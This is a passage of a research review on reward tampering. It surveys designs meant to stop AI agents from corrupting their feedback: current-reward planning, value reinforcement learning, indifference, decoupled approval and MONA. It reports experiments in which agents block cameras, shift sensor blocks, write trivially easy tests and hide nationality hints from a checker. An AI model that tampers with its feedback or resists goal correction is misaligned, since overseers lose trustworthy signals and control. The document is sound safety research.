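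Researchers also don't know why these models seek reward. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might use approval to protect another goal, for instance by avoiding changes to its values. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect that models want approval for its own sake: training may never require the reasoning that connects approval to a distant goal, so that reasoning could fade. A researcher who had examined o3's reasoning late in the run was less sure. In a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the researcher said that colleagues often found the model less worrying because they thought it only wanted reward on the current task, but the researcher's own conclusion was "we can't tell what it is". The difference matters for correction because, as *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests, a model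 protecting another goal might respond to safety training by revising its beliefs about graders while keeping its values.

An experiment could test Turner and Demski's disagreement. Researchers would train copies of one model on the same varied tasks, using a grader that makes known mistakes. Some copies would first learn to serve users reliably, and the others would start on the graded tasks immediately. Turner would be right that early values can hold if the first group's grader gap stayed near zero throughout a long run, while the same documents still produced a large gap in a model known to seek reward. Demski's explanation would be much stronger if the gap rose equally in both groups and rose less with a more accurate grader.

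To find out whether the arguments about tampering apply, researchers would also have to give the models a safe, simulated chance to change their own scores against the users' wishes. They could then convince some of the models that no score would ever affect them again. A model that wanted high scores for their own sake would still have a reason to change them, while one that wanted them only to protect another goal would not.

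## Designs that remove the motive to interfere

Nobody can yet say with confidence which trained models pursue high scores. Designers may therefore prefer agents that would gain nothing by interfering with their feedback, no matter how well the agents could predict the result. Some designs change how an agent evaluates its plans, while others change which feedback it learns from or the time horizon used in training.

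### Planning with the current reward function

The greenhouse agent that scored every simulated night with its present program had no reason to edit that program. Everitt and Hutter call this rule current-reward-function optimisation. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who needed it for Gödel machines, theoretical programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. If R_t is the reward function installed at time t, an agent choosing at time k maximises

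the sum over later times t of R_k(state at t), instead of R_t(state at t)

This design protects the rule that turns observations into a score. But people may want to correct that rule, which will change how the agent behaves. In one version of the design, the agent takes this change into account when it plans. In another, it plans as if it would always pursue its present goal, although it will follow whatever rule people install.

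Everitt and Hutter compare the two on their board of rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's reward function initially rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds. The function gets its correct values when the agent passes the user. As before, the agent can also reverse the value of either rocks or diamonds.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | Makes both objects valuable and collects both |
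| Current-reward planner that anticipates corrections | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Current-reward planner that ignores future corrections | Passes the user on its way and gathers diamonds |

Only the last agent does what the user wants. This guarantee assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could read the function, for example, the agent might gain by changing it to look more cooperative. The guarantee also requires the reward to depend on the state of the world and not on which function is installed.

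An agent that ignores future corrections prepares badly for them. Even if the grower will probably switch to saving money tomorrow, the agent may order a month's gas tonight. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, whereas an agent that anticipates changes does. Everitt and Hutter think the choice between the two designs depends on whether designers care more about that protection or about being able to correct the agent.

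Neither version stops the agent putting a candle under the thermometer. To prevent this, Everitt and Hutter adapt Hibbard's idea and apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. The reward function must then keep matching the way the agent represents those beliefs, even as the agent learns. Suppose the agent represents 90 per cent confidence that the greenhouse is warm as (0.9, 0.1), but after retraining represents it as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would now give more reward for a cold greenhouse. The agent therefore has to plan with its current way of representing the world, just as it plans with its current reward function.

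### Requiring two forecasts to agree

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, protect the signal on its way to the agent. Their agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function, and makes two forecasts of the reward r it will see in a state s:

- B(r | s) uses everything the agent knows about the world, including what has happened to its sensors.
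- C(r | s) is what the agent would expect if the reward reported the true utility of s, averaged over the utility functions it considers possible.

The agent may take an action only if B(r | s) = C(r | s) for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to.

The method should extend to other kinds of feedback, such as advice. Suppose the greenhouse agent is about to ask whether to heat tonight. As before, it thinks crop-minded and bill-minded growers are equally likely and would answer yes with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, so C gives "yes" a probability of 0.5. If the agent leaves the terminal alone, B also gives 0.5, so the constraint allows the agent to ask. If it rewires the terminal to return yes, B gives 1, so the constraint forbids the rewiring. This works even if the agent would have treated the forged answer as genuine. The designers don't have to list the forbidden actions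 or find the terminal inside the agent's model.

For the permitted actions, Everitt and Hutter prove that the value of an action a reduces to

Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

The sum runs over states s and utility functions u. The formula no longer includes the reward, so the agent can't gain by inflating it. The proof uses a version of conservation of expected ethics, a condition from *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015). This condition closely resembles unriggability, since the agent's actions can't change, on average, what it believes about its values.

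Armstrong shows that this must hold given any fact the agent might learn, not just on average. Suppose an agent thinks cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the right thing to produce. It can produce three of one or one of the other, and will learn which is easier before it acts. By producing three of the easier item, it expects to score 1.5, because that item has an even chance of being the right one. If it expects a reliable source to say that the harder item is right, it will avoid the source, because it could then score only 1. It will do this even though consulting the source would leave the probabilities of "cakes" and "deaths" at one-half each on average. The 2016 constraint applies separately in every possible state, so it covers facts of this kind if they are part of the state.

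In a chess example, the constraint changes the agent's decision. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a loss as −1, and 1/3 to one that scores it as 1. Both score a neutral position as 0. Without the constraint, the agent loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report 1. It values this plan at 1 because it expects to conclude from the report that losing was the goal. With the constraint, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position, which is worth 0.

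Everitt and Hutter also tested the design in a toy world with 20 states, 7 possible rewards and 10 candidate utility functions. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with a sensor stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, the design's constraint limited its agent to states with accurate sensors.

To build such an agent, designers need forecasts that agree whenever the sensors work. In the toy world, designers could derive C from B using two states known to be honest, but nobody has shown how to do this for an agent with a rich model of the world. The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. The test also misses some corruption. If a crossed wire swaps yes and no, both forecasts in the greenhouse example still give 0.5. The agent has no motive to cross the wires, but it could do so by accident and learn the opposite of what the grower wants.

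### Compensating the agent for a change of goal

Indifference removes an agent's motive to interfere with messages that correct its goal. Suppose the greenhouse agent is about to receive an instruction to stop maximising the crop, u, and start minimising the gas bill, v. It expects to score 60 if it keeps the crop goal and 20 if it switches to the bill goal. If it counted whichever score it ended up with, it would gain 40 by cutting the terminal's cable to block the instruction.

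Armstrong removes this gain by changing the agent's utility, at the moment of the switch, to

v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change is blocked)

where E is the expected value. The agent then expects 20 − 20 + 60 = 60, exactly what it expected before. It also gains nothing by provoking a switch to some trivial goal worth 500, because 500 − 500 + 60 is 60 too. Armstrong proves that the agent maximises its old goal until the switch and its new one afterwards, without trying to cause or prevent the switch.

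To give "the change is blocked" a definite meaning in the formula, Armstrong sends the instruction through a random device that almost always passes it on but has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently. The agent knows the real odds, so designers don't have to give it a false belief. Until the switch, the agent behaves as if it expected the device to block the instruction.

As a result, the agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain now, which is the design's worst side effect. Suppose burning the whole winter's gas tonight would raise the expected crop score from 60 to 60.1 and leave nothing to save under the bill goal. The agent expects 0 − 0 + 60.1 after the switch, so it burns the gas. Armstrong accepts that indifference requires this willingness.

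The agent also has no reason to maintain the equipment that delivers corrections, and might dismantle it for parts. It could build helper programs that can't receive corrections. Designers also don't want the agent to be indifferent to every change, because an unauthorized person might be making it, so they still have to specify which changes are legitimate and face the difficulties that Demski found.

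### Asking for approval now

An agent serving a person could evaluate its plans with that person's present judgement, much as a current-reward planner uses its present program. Christiano's approval-directed agents, as defined on Arbital, "take the action the user would most approve of". In the greenhouse, such an agent would reject the plan to persuade the grower that half-dead tomatoes are normal, because the grower would object to that plan today.

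Steven Byrnes (2026), in *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics*, follows Demski in treating this as a possible answer to the hard problem of wireheading, and describes two obstacles. First, nobody can inspect every plan. A person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, and useful AI work might need billions or trillions of evaluations, so the agent needs a learned substitute for the person, which may be wrong. Second, the substitute limits what the agent can do, because someone who doesn't understand a proposal in advanced nanotechnology can't judge whether it is good.

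The "IDA" in the title is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's programme for using AI systems to help people supervise stronger ones. Byrnes doubts that it can produce very powerful systems, but thinks that approval direction may work without it because something similar happens in people. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex could win Hugh's praise by tricking him into thinking that Alex is honest. But when considering the trick, Alex imagines what Hugh would think of it, feels ashamed, and drops the plan even if Hugh would never find out.

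This suggests that such a motive is compatible with general intelligence, at least in people, but it doesn't show how to build one. Alex also acts on what he believes Hugh values, which may differ from what Hugh really values. One commenter objected that if imagined approval drifts away from what is good, no feedback will correct it. Byrnes offers no plan for this, and doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a safe design.

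### Decoupled approval

Designers can collect real ratings instead of using a substitute for the person, but the agent may then interfere with those ratings. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reduces this risk by having people rate an action other than the one the agent takes. People rate the action's long-term merit, so the agent needs to maximise only the next rating.

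Their main algorithm repeats these steps:

1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action, a, from its policy. It also draws a second action, k, from the same policy, independently of the first. This is the *query*.
3. It performs a and asks for a rating of k.
4. It receives the rating of k, including any corruption that a has caused.
5. It makes k more likely in future if the rating is high, and less likely if the rating is negative. It makes no direct change to the probability of a.

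The agent may draw the same action twice, but the draws don't influence each other. In step 5 it changes the parameters of its policy by

learning rate × rating × g(k)

where g(k) is the direction that makes k more likely, technically the gradient of the logarithm of its probability.

To see why this helps, suppose the greenhouse agent can either heat the plants, which deserves a rating of 1, or press a hidden button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. It currently does each half the time.

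| Action taken | Rating if the query is "heat" | Rating if the query is "press" |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | 1 | 0 |
| Press | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

An ordinary learner is rated on the action it took, so it receives 1 for heating and 10 for pressing, and learns to press. The decoupled learner receives average ratings of 6 for heating and 5 for pressing. Pressing the button raises both averages by the same amount, so heating correctly stays ahead by 1.

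The general proof takes one line. Let D be the true rating of the query and c the amount that the agent's action adds to it. Because a and k are independent, the average update is proportional to

E[(D + c) × g(k)] = E[D × g(k)] + E[c] × E[g(k)]

The last term is zero because a policy's probabilities always sum to one. The policy can't make every action more likely, and the pushes g(k) cancel when weighted by those probabilities. That leaves E[D × g(k)], the average update the agent would have made from honest ratings. A single update can still move the policy in the wrong direction, for instance when the agent presses the button and happens to ask about pressing it.

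The proof assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all queries equally, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real situations. Suppose the agent instead emails the grower an advertisement for the button, which adds 10 only to ratings of pressing it. If the agent does this half the time, pressing averages 5 and heating 1, so it learns to press. If it does this less than 10 per cent of the time, pressing averages less than 1, so it learns to heat. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that the method can tolerate such actions while they are rare. But an advertisement that permanently changed the grower's mind would affect later ratings too, whatever the agent did next.

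### The REALab tests

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, the simulator that stores feedback in the distance between two blocks. The agent can corrupt the next reading by moving one block, or every later reading by moving the other. The task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor to unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

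| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Given the true reward directly, not through the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
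| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The policy-gradient version, which is the algorithm described above, tampered no more often than an agent that had never received feedback through the blocks. The Q-learning version needs a further correction because its updates would otherwise give too much weight to the actions it asks about most often. Without that correction, it tampered in 19 per cent of episodes.

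Much of the improvement came from maximising only the next rating. Agents trained on approval of their own actions gathered apples as intended and didn't go looking for opportunities to tamper. But when they came across a block, they threw it to get a high reading, then went back to the apples. Decoupling reduced this opportunistic tampering.

In these tests, a network trained on the true rewards supplied the approval instead of people, and the agents had about 100 million steps of experience, far more than people could rate. People may also find it hard to rate an action that never happens, since they have to imagine its effects. The results are averages over only two training runs, though these differed little except for the standard agents.

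### MONA

Tampering may take several steps that each look harmless. On Monday the greenhouse agent moves the thermometer closer to the heater, and for the rest of the week it gets full marks while using very little gas. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits Monday's action with some of the later reward, so the agent learns to move the thermometer even if nobody understands why that increases its reward.

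Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, stop reward from travelling back in this way. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent maximises

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later on. Moving the thermometer now pays only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer in advance.

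Farquhar and colleagues use the causal diagrams described earlier to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. It may therefore still try to mislead whoever is approving its current action. The design complements decoupling by protecting future feedback from present actions.

Their sensor-tampering test, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a small board with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, so the agent is meant to deliver only one. But if the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can deliver both. An episode lasts at most 50 steps, so the extra steps lose the agent less than the 1 it earns for the second box.

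Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent delivered one box. When Farquhar and colleagues made the approval less accurate, agents had to plan further ahead to succeed at all. Even when the approval was very noisy, agents performed well without tampering at some intermediate planning distance.

In another experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very easy tests. With MONA training and the same ratings, its measured scores were lower, but its code did better on separate, thorough tests.

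The protection disappears if approval depends on the outcome of the action. In a simulated loan office, a model rewrote applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval of the rewriting on the decision that a frozen copy of the model would make. The model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and the copy picked up the hints.

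A follow-up, Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined whether a learned overseer could replace the perfect one. The original project's published data, which come from neural-network agents, provide the comparison:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Delivered one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
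| MONA with Heath's best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With the learned overseer, the agent usually failed to do the task at all. Heath attributes this to insufficient training, since these runs lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original ones. An agent that can barely push a box gives only weak evidence about whether the overseer would prevent tampering. Heath also trained the overseer on examples of both tampering and intended behaviour, whereas MONA is meant to work when nobody can recognise the tampering.

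MONA's main drawback is that the agent can't learn good strategies that its overseer wouldn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. For this reason, they didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They also don't guarantee that MONA prevents tampering, because an agent might take the first step of a long scheme for some innocent reason and then be close enough to finish it.

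### The designs compared

| Design | What it protects | Main assumption | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reward planning, ignoring future corrections | The scoring rule | The rule affects the world only through the agent's actions | Poor preparation for corrections | Faked sensor readings, unless the rule scores beliefs |
| Value reinforcement learning | The signal on its way to the agent | The two forecasts agree whenever sensors are honest | Suitable forecasts are hard to build | Corruption that leaves the forecasts equal |
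| Indifference | Corrections to the goal | Designers can specify which corrections are legitimate | The agent sacrifices its later goal for tiny gains now | Neglect of the equipment that delivers corrections |
| Approval direction | The sender's future judgement | The agent models the sender's present judgement well | The agent can do only what the sender can evaluate | Errors in that model |
| Decoupled approval | The rating of each action | Tampering changes all ratings equally | People must rate actions that may never happen | Actions that improve only their own ratings |
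| MONA | Later feedback | Approval doesn't depend on actual results | The agent misses good plans nobody foresees | Tampering within a single step |

Designers can combine some of these designs. For example, an agent that uses decoupled ratings over short horizons would have less reason to corrupt either present or future feedback. Everitt and Hutter combine current-reward planning with rewards based on beliefs.

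### Accidents

An agent with no motive to interfere can still do so by accident. In REALab, even the agent that learned nothing from the blocks disturbed them in 6 per cent of episodes, presumably by bumping into them while collecting apples.

Penalties work much better against accidental tampering than against tampering the agent has a motive for. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector that caught tampering by a standard agent in 98 per cent of episodes, and used it to penalise two kinds of agent. The agent that had nothing to gain by moving the blocks became more careful, and its tampering fell from 6 to 2 per cent. The standard agent learned to shift each block a little at a time, and in 46 per cent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. This is a good reason to remove the motive before adding a penalty.

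These designs also need ordinary protection, such as a sturdy cable and a second way to reach the grower. Indifferent agents and current-reward planners that ignore corrections need it most, because neither has a reason to keep the correction equipment working.

### Reliance on good judgement

Approval direction, decoupled approval and MONA depend on a person, or a model of one, who can tell in advance whether an action is wise. Value reinforcement learning assumes that an untampered reward equals the true utility, so it depends on accurate judgement of results. Current-reward planning and indifference don't need anyone to rate individual actions, but someone still has to supply the right goal and notice when it is wrong.

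None of the designs corrects honest errors in human judgement. A grower who mistakes spider mite damage for thirst will approve of more watering, so an agent will learn to water more even if it never tampers with the ratings. The designs don't prevent flattery either. A chatbot can earn approval with a single agreeable answer, so a short horizon doesn't help, and a user who likes being flattered will rate that answer highly whether or not the chatbot has given it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't prevent this, and suggest combining it with methods that help people judge individual answers better.
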